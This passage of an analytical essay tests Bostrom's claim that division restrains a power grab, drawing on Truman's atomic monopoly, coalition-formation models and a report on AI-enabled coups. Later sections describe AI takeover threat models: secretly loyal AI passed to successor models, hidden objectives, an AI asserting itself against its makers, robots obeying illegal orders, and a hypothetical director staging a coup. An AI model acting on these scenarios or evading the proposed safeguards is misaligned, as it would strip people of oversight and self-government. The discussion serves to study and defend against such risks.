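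The Crossroads report comes closest to meeting the test for division, because senior people took an attack seriously and it did not happen. But the Joint Chiefs treated the decision as the President's, and he did not want such a war. Gentile does not describe him favouring the proposal and then giving way to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission or a rival service. The Chiefs were also worried about a surprise attack on the United States, and were not asking him to use the monopoly to create a world government.

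This distinction may explain much of the disagreement about how common such ideas were. In *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a University of Maryland scholar found it "remarkable how few responsible people" suggested using the monopoly to preserve it. Gentile includes officers who were willing to strike first in a war they thought was coming, a larger group than those who wanted a war to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

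The best-known episodes came after the Soviet test of August 1949. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had muffled official discussion of the subject, but that many Americans were still talking about it.

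*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's general review of American strategy, also belongs to this later period. A small team under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote it between February and April 1950, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. *NSC 68* rejected preventive war. It said that an atomic attack could seriously damage the Soviet capacity to make war, but doubted that even destroying every planned target would make Moscow seek terms or keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe.

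These later episodes are only indirect evidence about the years of monopoly. By 1950 an attack could no longer stop the Soviet Union from building its first bomb, and Soviet atomic retaliation was becoming a danger. The new threat also gave some Americans a stronger reason to strike soon. Anderson's removal is weak evidence of how the administration would have treated him earlier, because he had been giving similar lectures since 1947 and lost his post only after his views appeared in the press.

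### Other explanations of the restraint

One common explanation for American restraint is that the United States had too few bombs. The table compares the Department of Energy's figures, given earlier, with the higher count in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, by the political scientist Scott Sigmund Gartner.

| Year | Gartner | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
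| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |

*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) notes that the government did not publish its stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993. The arsenal was small until 1948 on either count. For that year, Gartner's figure of 110 bombs would have been enough for one on each of seventy Soviet cities, but the Department of Energy's figure of 50 would not.

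Military planners also studied an atomic attack on seventy cities. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that a committee of the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs then wrote this assumption into their emergency war plan, Offtackle. According to Gentile, the committee found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but do little to weaken the public's will to fight, and might strengthen it.

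This is good evidence against a quick victory in 1949, but it doesn't explain why the arsenal was so small. The Maryland scholar points out that Truman could have put more resources into making bombs, and that the stockpile grew after the Berlin crisis began. Stalin also privately feared the American arsenal while pretending otherwise. Japan had surrendered after two atomic attacks, but it was already close to defeat, so its surrender is weak evidence of what the Soviet Union would have done.

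The likely loss of Western Europe was a more immediate reason for caution. Early American studies concluded that Soviet forces could easily overrun much of it, and in 1948 planners hoped only to retreat to the Rhine and hold there. Ojserkis argues that Soviet superiority in conventional forces was real, though Truman's officials may have exaggerated it. Other historians have disputed that the Soviet Union was strong enough to take the offensive. If Ojserkis is right, an American attack might have led to the conquest the government was trying to prevent.

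Here too, Truman's own choices contributed to the weakness. He could have kept a larger army in Europe, at great expense. The Maryland scholar asks why the administration left the West so vulnerable, and argues that if it was relying on the monopoly to offset Soviet tanks, it should have been more anxious to keep it. The criticism is fair, but Truman still had to decide in 1948 with the forces he had.

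Lack of bombs and fear for Europe would have restrained a unified government as much as a divided one. They also strengthen the doubt that the American lead was ever a decisive strategic advantage.

The Maryland scholar puts most weight on a moral objection to starting wars. Americans saw themselves as people who fought only when attacked, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened this belief. Many responded to suggestions of preventive war by saying that "of course" the United States could not do such a thing. The scholar argues that Truman could have won support for such a war only by arranging events so that the Soviet Union appeared to be the aggressor.

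This moral objection applied more to starting a war than to using the bomb in one. In NSC-30, officials worried that an early debate on atomic use would confront the American public with a moral question before people understood what it meant for their security. They also thought "every sound citizen in Western Europe" would condemn the United States if it renounced the bomb. The officials had an interest in keeping the weapon available and cited no surveys, but Allen also expected the public to demand its use in wartime.

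Such a norm counts as division if the voters who hold it stop their leaders from starting a war the leaders want. If the leaders hold it too, it is one of the government's common goals. Truman wrote that the nation did not believe in aggression or preventive war, so at least by his own account he agreed with the public.

Wellerstein emphasizes Truman's personal aversion to the bomb. In the spring of 1948, when the military was pressing for custody of the bombs, Truman told the Atomic Energy commissioners, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." He repeated the thought a few weeks later, after hearing about the new bombs just tested in the Pacific. Wellerstein suggests that Truman may have put off deciding when the country would use atomic weapons because he did not want to think about it.

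Much of this evidence comes from Lilienthal, who was Truman's ally in the fight over custody and had reason to remember such remarks. But Lilienthal's diary fits what Truman did. Truman kept the bombs away from the military during a serious crisis, against the united advice of its leaders. Still, in September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that nobody need doubt he would if necessary. His aversion is therefore better evidence that he would not have started an atomic war than that he would never have used the bomb.

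Other presidents may have been similarly cautious. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. But later presidents faced an enemy that could strike back with nuclear weapons, so their caution is weaker evidence about restraint under a monopoly.

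Some officials may have thought there was no hurry. The Soviet test in 1949 came sooner than many capable American scientists had expected. The United States also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, which may have encouraged false hopes that the monopoly would last. The Maryland scholar accepts this as part of the explanation but doubts that it is enough, because even a ten-year monopoly would eventually have ended. Some people inside the government also gave clear warnings, including General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, who told the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years.

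The diplomat George Kennan gave a better reason to think that time favoured the United States. He argued that Stalin was much more patient than Hitler, and that Soviet communism would eventually collapse if the West prevented it from expanding. Anyone who believed this could expect the monopoly to end and still see no need for war. According to Wellerstein, Truman also expected the Soviets to get the bomb and put his hopes in diplomacy.

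Institutional division is a weaker explanation than any of these. The best evidence for it is that the military wanted the bombs and could not get them. But the military had asked for custody so that it could respond quickly once the President had approved an attack, and the President himself refused. Wellerstein concludes that Truman helped to prevent atomic use by keeping the decision for himself.

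The record also contains little sign of the fear Bostrom attributes to conspirators, that a smaller clique might later push them out. Royall and Forrestal complained of delay, confusion and uncertainty about the President's intentions, but they did not argue that victory over the Soviet Union would leave one part of the American government at the mercy of another. Perhaps this fear would have appeared if they had come closer to ruling the world, but it cannot explain much about a plan they never adopted.

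Several of these explanations could be true at once, and any of them might have been enough to prevent an attack. A president who hates atomic bombs, has few of them and expects to lose Europe has enough reason not to attack, even without an obstructive Congress. The American case therefore gives little support to the idea that unity would have made a takeover more likely. It does not refute the idea either, because Truman never tested how far Congress or his officials would have gone to stop him.

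### A unified America with Truman's values

If everyone in the American government had shared Truman's goals and faithfully carried out his decisions, Admiral Ofstie would not have called for preventive war, and Forrestal would not have fought for custody. This government would almost certainly have refrained from an unprovoked atomic attack, because Truman did not want one. It might still have used the bomb if the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe.

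It might also have built fewer weapons than the real government did. According to Ross, Truman supported atomic testing and authorized work on the hydrogen bomb partly because of anti-communist pressure at home. He made the latter decision in 1950, after the monopoly had ended, but it illustrates how other people's goals could push him toward a larger arsenal.

A simple calculation shows why unity matters so little in this case. Let w be the chance that a president wants to exploit the monopoly by attacking, and b the chance that others would stop him if he tried. The chance of an attack is then w × (1 − b), or w if nobody can stop him. Suppose b is 0.5. For a president like Truman, with w at perhaps 0.02, removing every check raises the chance of an attack from 0.01 to 0.02. For a president with w at 0.5, it raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the same checks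 reduce the chance of an attack far more when the president is aggressive.

A unified America with General Anderson's values would have been much more dangerous than the real one, because no one, including Truman, would have refused to act on them. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on what the unified agent wants. His AI is worrying partly because it may value more resources without limit and not mind taking risks, which is very different from Truman's attitude to the bomb.

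A reasonable objection is that Truman's values were partly a product of divided government. He learned from Stimson, listened to Lilienthal and had to answer to voters. A leader surrounded by people who agreed with him might have thought less carefully. But advisers could also mislead him. Wellerstein believes that Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto, which left Truman with a false idea of what he was about to bomb. Disagreement among advisers gives a leader more to consider but does not guarantee that he will understand his choices better.

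### A divided America whose commanders could act alone

Suppose Truman had given the bombs to the military in 1946 and let each senior commander decide when to use them. The government would have been more divided, since several people could have made the most important decision, and it would also have been more likely to use the bomb.

Whether division restrains a group depends on how many of its members must agree before it can act. Suppose three bodies each independently have an even chance of approving a strike. The group will attack one time in eight if all three must consent, but seven times in eight if any one of them can strike alone, even though each body's goals are the same in both cases.

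Even if each commander were cautious, the combined risk could be considerable. If each of ten commanders had a 2 per cent chance of using an atomic weapon in a crisis, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Real officers would not act independently, because they share training, orders and information. If discipline held them all back, the risk could be lower than 18 per cent, but it could not fall below 2 per cent unless each commander became more cautious.

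The United States came close to this arrangement in August 1945. Truman had left the conduct of the atomic attacks to the military, which bombed Nagasaki without a new decision from him. If he had decided on each bomb separately, he might have waited for Japan's response to the first. The only use of atomic weapons in war came when the President had the least control over them.

In 1948 Royall suggested that the Joint Chiefs might authorize atomic use, which would have been a partial return to that system. The Chiefs would have decided as a committee, so this would have been safer than letting each commander decide. But their willingness to consider a preventive strike suggests that it would have been less safe than leaving the decision to Truman. Ross reports Wellerstein's view that the atomic age might have been far more destructive if Truman had given the military control earlier and more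 completely.

The problem continued after the monopoly ended. During the Korean War, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, whose words and actions had alarmed him, and transferred a small number of atomic weapons to military custody. Wellerstein infers an unspoken bargain in which the transfer signalled Truman's support for the military in exchange for the removal of a popular general. Truman kept sole authority to order the weapons' use.

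Loosely worded orders could also have weakened the President's control. After the fighting in Korea stopped, officials drafted instructions for the American commander in case the communists attacked again. According to Department of State files, one official warned that a sentence on emergency action "could easily be read very broadly", and proposed adding that it did not cover atomic weapons. The commander might otherwise have gone beyond the government's intentions while believing that he was following orders.

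Later governments gave up some of this control. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin notes that the United States gave some field commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons. None of them used it, which is some evidence that discipline and fear of retaliation can restrain people who can act alone. But fear of retaliation would have been a much weaker restraint during the monopoly, when the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons.

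Rivalry can also increase the number of weapons. Norris names competition among the armed services as one of three forces behind the growth of the American arsenal, which peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Each service wanted its own nuclear missions. In 1956 and 1957, an army general told a congressional committee that the army alone would need 151,000 weapons. This happened after the monopoly ended, but a similar contest between 1945 and 1949 could have helped produce the large arsenal that Bostrom's harsher course required.

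One officer with a few bombs could have started a war, but to take over the world, the United States would have had to control what remained of the Soviet Union and prevent anyone else from building a bomb. That would have required armies, occupation governments, inspectors and years of cooperation, and people who opposed the war could have obstructed that work long after the first attack. Division can therefore make the first use of a weapon more likely and lasting control harder to establish.

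## Whether a group that seizes power would turn on itself

A group that seizes power may later turn on some of its own members. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which any majority can seize power. Sixty of them do so and disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and after that perhaps twenty of the thirty-five disenfranchise the other fifteen. He stops there, but nothing in the example prevents a majority of the twenty from doing the same again. Someone who joined the original sixty without knowing who would prevail would have a one in three chance of being among the last twenty.

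Bostrom expects the hundred to uphold the existing norms because they would fear such a sequence of expulsions. But this reasoning depends on whether the expulsions would continue indefinitely. If the members could foresee where the expulsions would stop, those who expected to remain would have a reason to start them.

### A model of ruling groups

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out where such expulsions would stop. They published the model in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

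Each person in the model has some power, which could come from soldiers, money or supporters. Under majority rule, some members of a ruling group can expel the rest if together they hold more than half of the group's power. Those expelled lose their power permanently and cannot return as anyone's allies. Nobody can make a binding promise, so members will break a pledge of loyalty if they gain by it. In the simplest version, members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each remaining member's share grows with every expulsion. Members also look ahead, caring about whether they will belong to the group that rules in the end and placing no value on holding power briefly before then.

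A ruling group is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself safe from further expulsions. This definition refers to itself, so it has to be applied to the smallest groups first and then to larger ones. The model allows any distribution of power, but the answer is simplest when the members are nearly equal in power, meaning that a larger group always has more power than a smaller one and two separate groups of the same size never tie exactly.

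One person ruling alone is stable because nobody is left to expel him. A group of two is unstable because the slightly more powerful member can expel the other. In a group of three, any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he can see that his partner would then expel him, so all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

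Groups of four and five are unsafe because three of their members hold a majority and can trust one another not to carry out further expulsions. The same is true of six, where the strongest three hold slightly more than half of the power. A group of seven is self-enforcing because three members are too few to expel the others. Four, five or six could do so, but they would then shrink to three, and those who expected to lose their places would refuse to take part.

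The same reasoning works at every size. If a group of k members is self-enforcing, any larger group of up to 2k members contains k people who can expel the rest and stop there. A group of 2k + 1 is self-enforcing, because k members are less than half of it and any larger subgroup would itself shrink. Starting from one member, doubling and adding one each time gives self-enforcing groups of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

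| Self-enforcing size | Larger groups that shrink to it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 8 to 14 |
| 15 | 16 to 30 |
| 31 | 32 to 62 |
| 63 | 64 to 126 |

These are the sizes in the 2008 paper, which lists 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. The numbers depend on small details. If all members had exactly equal power, half of a group could never expel the other half, and the self-enforcing sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Among a hundred people, a larger group is certain to have more power than a smaller one only if each person's power is within about 1 per cent of the average. Power is never spread that evenly in a real organization, so the numbers mainly illustrate the reasoning.

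### The hundred in the model

The group of 60 that seizes power in Bostrom's example is not self-enforcing and would shrink to 31. The same is true of his later groups of 35 and 20, which would shrink to 31 and 15.

The group of sixty would not form if people looked ahead. Stronger members get larger shares of the spoils, so each survivor does better with weak partners. The 29 strongest conspirators would therefore expect to lose their places and would refuse to join. That would leave 31 willing people out of a hundred, far short of a majority. The plan would fail, so the model supports Bostrom so far.

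But if the sixty conspirators recruited three more people, the 63 could seize power and keep it. They would be a majority of the hundred, and they would be safe from one another. Rebels would need at least 32 of the 63 to break up the group, but any group of 32 to 62 would shrink to 31, so the rebels could offer lasting places to only 31 people, one fewer than they need. With equal shares, each member would hold a sixty-third of the power instead of a hundredth, a gain of 59 per cent.

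In the model, members' fear of being removed next determines which group takes power but does not prevent a takeover. For example, it rules out a group of 60 but allows one of 63.

A later, more general model helps show when the fear would be enough. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, found that societies often resist changes that would make them more efficient because of the further changes that would follow. Bostrom's reasoning about norms is very similar. They also found that an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that enough people prefer to it are unstable. Rule by 60 is one such alternative, but rule by 63 is stable, and 63 people prefer it to the present arrangement.

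In an organization of 127, nobody could profitably start a purge, because the largest self-enforcing group inside it has 63 members, just short of half. This stability would make the members safer, but it may make the organization more dangerous to outsiders. All 127 could agree to use their advantage against everyone else, with less fear of one another than the hundred have.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. If an expulsion requires two thirds of the group's power, the self-enforcing sizes are closer together (1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and 92), and 92 of the hundred would end up ruling. With the higher threshold, 29 fewer people are expelled, but the remaining group can still take over. The fear of a purge would disappear only if every member had to consent, and then a single member could also veto the takeover.

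### One dominant member

In the model, a person who holds more than half of all the power ends up ruling alone. He can expel everyone else at once, so any group that includes him is unsafe for the other members.

A person with slightly less than half of the power can end up worse off than someone weaker. Suppose four people have 16, 7, 6 and 5 units of power, 34 in all. If the strongest joined one or two of the others, he would have more than half of the new group's power and could expel them, so nobody who looks ahead will join him. The other three have 18 units between them, which is enough to remove him, and none of them can then safely remove another, so the three rule together. If he had 19 units, he would outweigh all three combined and become dictator.

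Acemoglu and colleagues give general conditions under which the most powerful people are left out of the ruling group. *Too Big to Prevail* makes a similar prediction for groups that settle the final division of a prize only after they have formed. A strong member could use his position to demand a new split, which makes others reluctant to join him. The paper also reports experiments in which being too strong was a handicap.

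Control of an AI could quickly create a dominant member. Suppose a project is directed by a committee of seven with about equal influence, and one member arranges for the AI to obey only him. If the AI gives him a decisive advantage over the whole world, it also gives him one over his six colleagues. They would have reason to stop him before he finished, as the three weaker people do in the example, but if they noticed too late, they would have no way to combine against him.

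The committee could protect itself by dividing control of the AI. If the system acted only on instructions from at least five of the seven members, no single member could use it against the others. This would work only if the rule also covered changes to the system. An engineer who could secretly rewrite the rule might have more power than any member.

The AI itself may also be the dominant member. Bostrom writes on page 95 that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the power lies more immediately in the system, which might successfully assert itself against its makers. In the model, any coalition of the people on the committee would then hold less than half of the power, so whether they trusted one another would no longer matter much.

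### Binding promises

Every expulsion in the model is possible only because nobody can make a binding promise not to carry it out. If the sixty could use the new methods of commitment in Bostrom's note 36 to bind themselves never to expel one another, none of them would need to fear the next round, and they could take power without finding three more recruits. All hundred could also stay together if they bound themselves before anyone left.

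Binding promises also make smaller groups possible. Any 51 of the hundred would be a majority, and each would get a larger share than in a group of 63. If 51 people could make a binding agreement first, they would have a reason to leave out the other 49. In this case, solving the coordination problem makes a takeover easier and means fewer people benefit from it.

A method of commitment that only some members can use may break up a group that was safe without it. Suppose the 63 are already in power when 32 of them find a way to bind themselves to one another. Those 32 can now expel the other 31 and stop there, although a group of 32 would have been unstable without that commitment. The members would be better protected if they all bound themselves at the start and nobody could make a private agreement later.

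Lie detection is one technology that might make promises more credible. In two notes on page 270, Bostrom writes that political and business leaders could be tested on whether they were really serving their constituents or shareholders, and that dictators could use reliable lie detectors to find seditious generals. He adds that unless self-deception could also be detected, such tests would favour people who believe their own propaganda.

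If every member of a ruling group could test every other member's sincerity, secret plots would be harder to organize and the group might hold together at almost any size. But if only the leader could use the test, he could find his opponents one at a time before they found each other. Such a test is also weaker than a binding promise, because a conspirator may intend to keep his word today and change his mind after he has won.

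An AI might be able to enforce the agreement directly. The members could design it to carry out the takeover but refuse any order to disarm, imprison or exclude one of them, so the agreement would no longer depend on anyone's good faith. But they would have to be sure that the AI would behave this way, that it would still do so after it became more capable, and that none of them could alter it. A group that could solve these problems would probably have solved much of the problem of controlling an AI, and its members would then have little to fear from one another.

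### Outside opposition

The model includes only the people competing for power, but real rulers also have to worry about everybody else. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) distinguishes internal threats to a regime, such as palace coups or the collapse of its supporting coalition, from external ones, such as mass protests and revolutions. A purge may protect a ruler from his colleagues but leave too few people to deal with a revolution.

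A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose it takes at least 60 people to command the troops, run the ministries and watch the borders, and so to hold power against the outside world. If 35 of the 60 expelled the others, they would soon lose everything. Nobody would gain from the purge, so the group of 60 would be self-enforcing after all. If the minimum were 40, a group of 40 would be self-enforcing, groups of 41 to 80 would shrink to 40, and the next self-enforcing size would be 81, so the hundred would end up with 81 rulers.

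A capable AI could lower this minimum by replacing soldiers, police and officials. A handful of people might then be able to hold power that once took sixty to hold, and the other members would lose the protection of being needed. Egorov and Sonin note that dictators often appoint loyal people to jobs that require competence. A ruler with an AI that was both competent and obedient would not have to choose between loyalty and skill, so he would lose one of his main reasons for sharing power with able colleagues.

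A decisive strategic advantage weakens outside opposition almost by definition, so the simple version of the model, with nobody outside the group, may fit a ruler who already has that advantage better than it fits an ordinary dictator. But while a project is still competing with rivals for the advantage, its members need one another, and a purge could make them lose their lead.

### Uncertainty and mistakes

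The 29 conspirators refuse to join the sixty because they know they would be expelled later, but in practice they might not know this. If each of the sixty has the same chance of being among the final 31, and the survivors share power equally, the expected share of someone who joins is 31/60 × 1/31, or one sixtieth. That is more than the hundredth he has now. If he cares only about his expected share, he should join, even though he has nearly an even chance of being expelled.

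Someone with diminishing returns to power might decide differently. If he values a share of power at its square root, staying with the hundred is worth 0.1, and joining the sixty is worth 31/60 × √(1/31), or about 0.093, so he should narrowly refuse. If expulsion meant prison or death, the margin would be much larger. So when people do not know who will be expelled next, Bostrom's coordination problem depends partly on their attitude to risk, which he counts as a separate restraint.

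The same uncertainty can break up the group of 63. If 32 members rebel, one of the 32 will later be expelled. When everyone knows who that is, he refuses to join and the rebellion fails. But if nobody knows, each rebel has a 31 in 32 chance of keeping his place. On the square-root measure, joining the rebellion is worth about 0.174 and staying is worth 0.126, assuming an expelled member loses only his power. A member would refuse to join only if he thought expulsion was at least about twelve times as bad as his present place is good. Real conspirators would seldom know who would be expelled next, so even a group of the right size might not be safe for long.

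Poor foresight does not prevent a takeover either. Shortsighted conspirators would join the sixty because a sixtieth is better than a hundredth. If a bare majority then expelled the rest each time, the group would shrink from 60 to 31, 16, 9, 5, 3 and 2, and finally to one person. This is the unravelling that Bostrom describes, carried to its end. It would be a disaster for 59 of the sixty, but the world would still have a dictator. A superintelligent adviser could tell the conspirators to recruit three more people, which might protect them from one another but would not protect anybody else.

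Chance events could also break up the group. If one of the 63 died, the remaining 62 would no longer be self-enforcing, and 31 of them could expel the other half. A single death probably wouldn't have this effect in a real government, but the example shows that the stability of the 63 depends much less on trust than on each member's calculations about what the others will do.

### Norms

The people in the model have no loyalty or scruples, and they break any law when they would gain by it. The model implies that a hundred ordinary colleagues with no outside authority over them would already have expelled 37 members, whether or not they wanted to rule the world. Most organizations do not behave like this. Their members can go to court, and many would refuse to rob a colleague even if they could get away with it.

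This leaves a better version of Bostrom's argument. Members of a project may feel safe now because laws and habits protect them, and may fear that a takeover would destroy that protection. No court would have authority over a group that had overthrown every government. Even a member who could not say who would expel whom might think it wiser to leave the courts in place.

However, norms that stop colleagues from turning on one another might not stop them from turning on foreigners, particularly if they thought a rival was about to do the same. Loyalty within the group would then make the takeover easier by working like a binding promise. To prevent a takeover, norms would have to make members expose the plan or refuse to take part.

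The 63 may be in greater danger of being exposed beforehand than of betraying one another after they win. They have to find one another and agree on a plan before the other 37 learn of it. If each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing the plan, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁶³, or about 47 per cent. For a group of 31 it would be about 27 per cent. Of the two groups, only the larger can hold together afterwards, but it is harder to assemble in secret.

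## Firms, governments and alliances in control of an AI

Even if the leaders of a company or government trusted one another enough to seize power with an AI, their employees might be able to stop them. That depends on how much of the work still needs people.

### Staff, leaders and customers

On pages 83 and 84, Bostrom distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A national laboratory might employ thousands of researchers while a controlling group, made up of a president and a few advisers, decides what it does. The coordination problem Bostrom describes arises within this group, because its members would share power after a takeover. The staff might gain nothing from a takeover, so they have less reason to keep it secret.

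Once a project sells its AI, customers also have some control over it, so Grace thought a very capable AI might not be a strategic unit. A hospital and an army might run the same program, but nobody could direct both copies toward one plan.

In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an economic reason to expect this. He wrote that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought possible but unlikely. If one firm came to dominate the economy, he thought others would probably seize its assets by force before it could seize theirs.

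Budgets have grown since Christiano wrote this in 2014. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, mentions a plan to spend 500 billion dollars on data centres. By Christiano's arithmetic, a project with that much money would need only a 20-fold gain. The comparison is rough because the spending would take several years, but it makes his objection much weaker.

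A company can also sell a technology without giving up control of its best version. AI companies often use their newest models privately for months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Such delays could matter much more once AI does the research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company might then sell one model to the whole world while keeping a far more capable one to itself. Many people would control the copies it had sold, as Grace expected, but the company could still direct every copy of the unreleased model.

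### Orders that people can refuse

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, as Davidson and colleagues point out, and these people sometimes refuse. Soldiers have often declined to join coups, and employees have exposed their companies' misconduct.

One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals helped make the dismissal a public scandal, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

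Refusal is probably a weaker check on seizing power than on keeping it. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces this small can succeed if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Governing afterwards takes the cooperation of many more people.

AI companies have depended on their staff in a similar way. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One of the directors who had voted to remove him also signed it. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who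 had removed him left the board.

OpenAI was clearly not a unified agent that week. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff accept the decision. But one internal check can defeat another, and when the staff brought him back, they weakened the board that was supposed to restrain him.

The employees' threat worked because OpenAI could not quickly replace them and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If an AI could do their work, the company would lose much less by letting them go. If the company also had a decisive advantage, no rival could catch up by hiring them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about a firm that has already won, though it is good evidence about one that is still competing for talent.

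### Workers who would not refuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could free leaders from depending on other people. They consider systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers.

An institution might openly replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader, even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, some engineers want a company's AI to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue successfully that this would harm productivity, so the AI refuses only illegal orders. In another, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders.

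Leaders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to them. A chief executive might tell the systems that do his company's research to build this loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, and armed forces might eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that this deception was still basic and easy to discover. In a test they cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Outside inspectors might therefore need much deeper access than a company wanted to give them.

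A third danger is that a few leaders keep the strongest systems for themselves. The report estimates that one company could run between one million and ten billion AI systems by 2030 if they use computation as efficiently as the human brain. As these systems took over the company's research, fewer employees would need access to the best models. Eventually the employees might not know how capable those models were.

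A hypothetical scenario in the report combines all of these dangers. The director of a government AI project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He then has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into all their successors, which the armed forces deploy. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

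AI workers could also make exposure less likely. Suppose a plan needs 100 officials, each of whom independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI replace the officials and all react the same way, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because officials influence one another and copies with different information may react differently.

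If Davidson and colleagues are right, a project could begin with many people in control and have only one by the time it gained a decisive advantage. The winner of the internal struggle could replace even his allies with AI, so those allies would lose the protection that a self-enforcing coalition depends on. Davidson and colleagues add that if this happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the new rulers might go on to control the rest of the world. These rulers would then have solved the coordination problem at home before trying to form a singleton.

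### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to rebuild these checks before leaders can do without human staff. They say AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces should develop their systems with AI from several independent projects, so that one compromised supplier could not control all the systems.

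Companies would have to enforce these rules even against senior executives. They could divide the work so that the team that writes a model's rules does not also train it, and have several people review all the code. After training, they could record a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the model. Outside auditors would examine the model and its training data, and a separate team would try to break through all these protections. Employees, auditors and legislators would also have access to powerful models to help them check what the leaders were doing.

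Anthropic has written a rule of this kind for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They write that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

The comparison with a soldier is imperfect because Anthropic writes the document, trains the model on it and can change both, whereas a general cannot rewrite a soldier's conscience. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" on related grounds. A real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and the article argues that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. Publishing the rule may still help, since outsiders can test whether the model follows it and complain if the company removes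 it.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But some could not be removed without another party's consent or knowledge. For example, a government cannot change its contract with an AI company on its own, and a legislature that received regular reports would notice if they stopped. This protection would fail if the company and the government wanted the same thing.

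They also think many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A leader who had never considered a coup might ask an unrestricted AI how to achieve his goals and learn that seizing power was the best way. Without access to such a system, he might never try. This is plausible, but it offers little protection against someone already determined to rule.

The safeguards would also have drawbacks. Reviews and records slow research, and a court might later demand the records as evidence. In a war or a close race, leaders could say they had no time for such precautions, just when they were most likely to rush new systems into use. A rule to follow the law gives little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law requires.

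Sharing powerful systems more widely lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk that terrorists or foreign governments will obtain them. Davidson and colleagues would therefore vary access by ability, letting many people use an AI's strategic advice but only a few have access to its weapons research, under the supervision of several government bodies.

Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they would protect a country from its own leaders more than they would protect other countries from it. If a legislature voted to disarm every rival state and the courts approved, there would be no coup, and an AI that followed only domestic law might have no reason to refuse. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests a rule that might cover this case. The United States could specify that its AI must never help it overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt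 to create an AI without this restriction. But he thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

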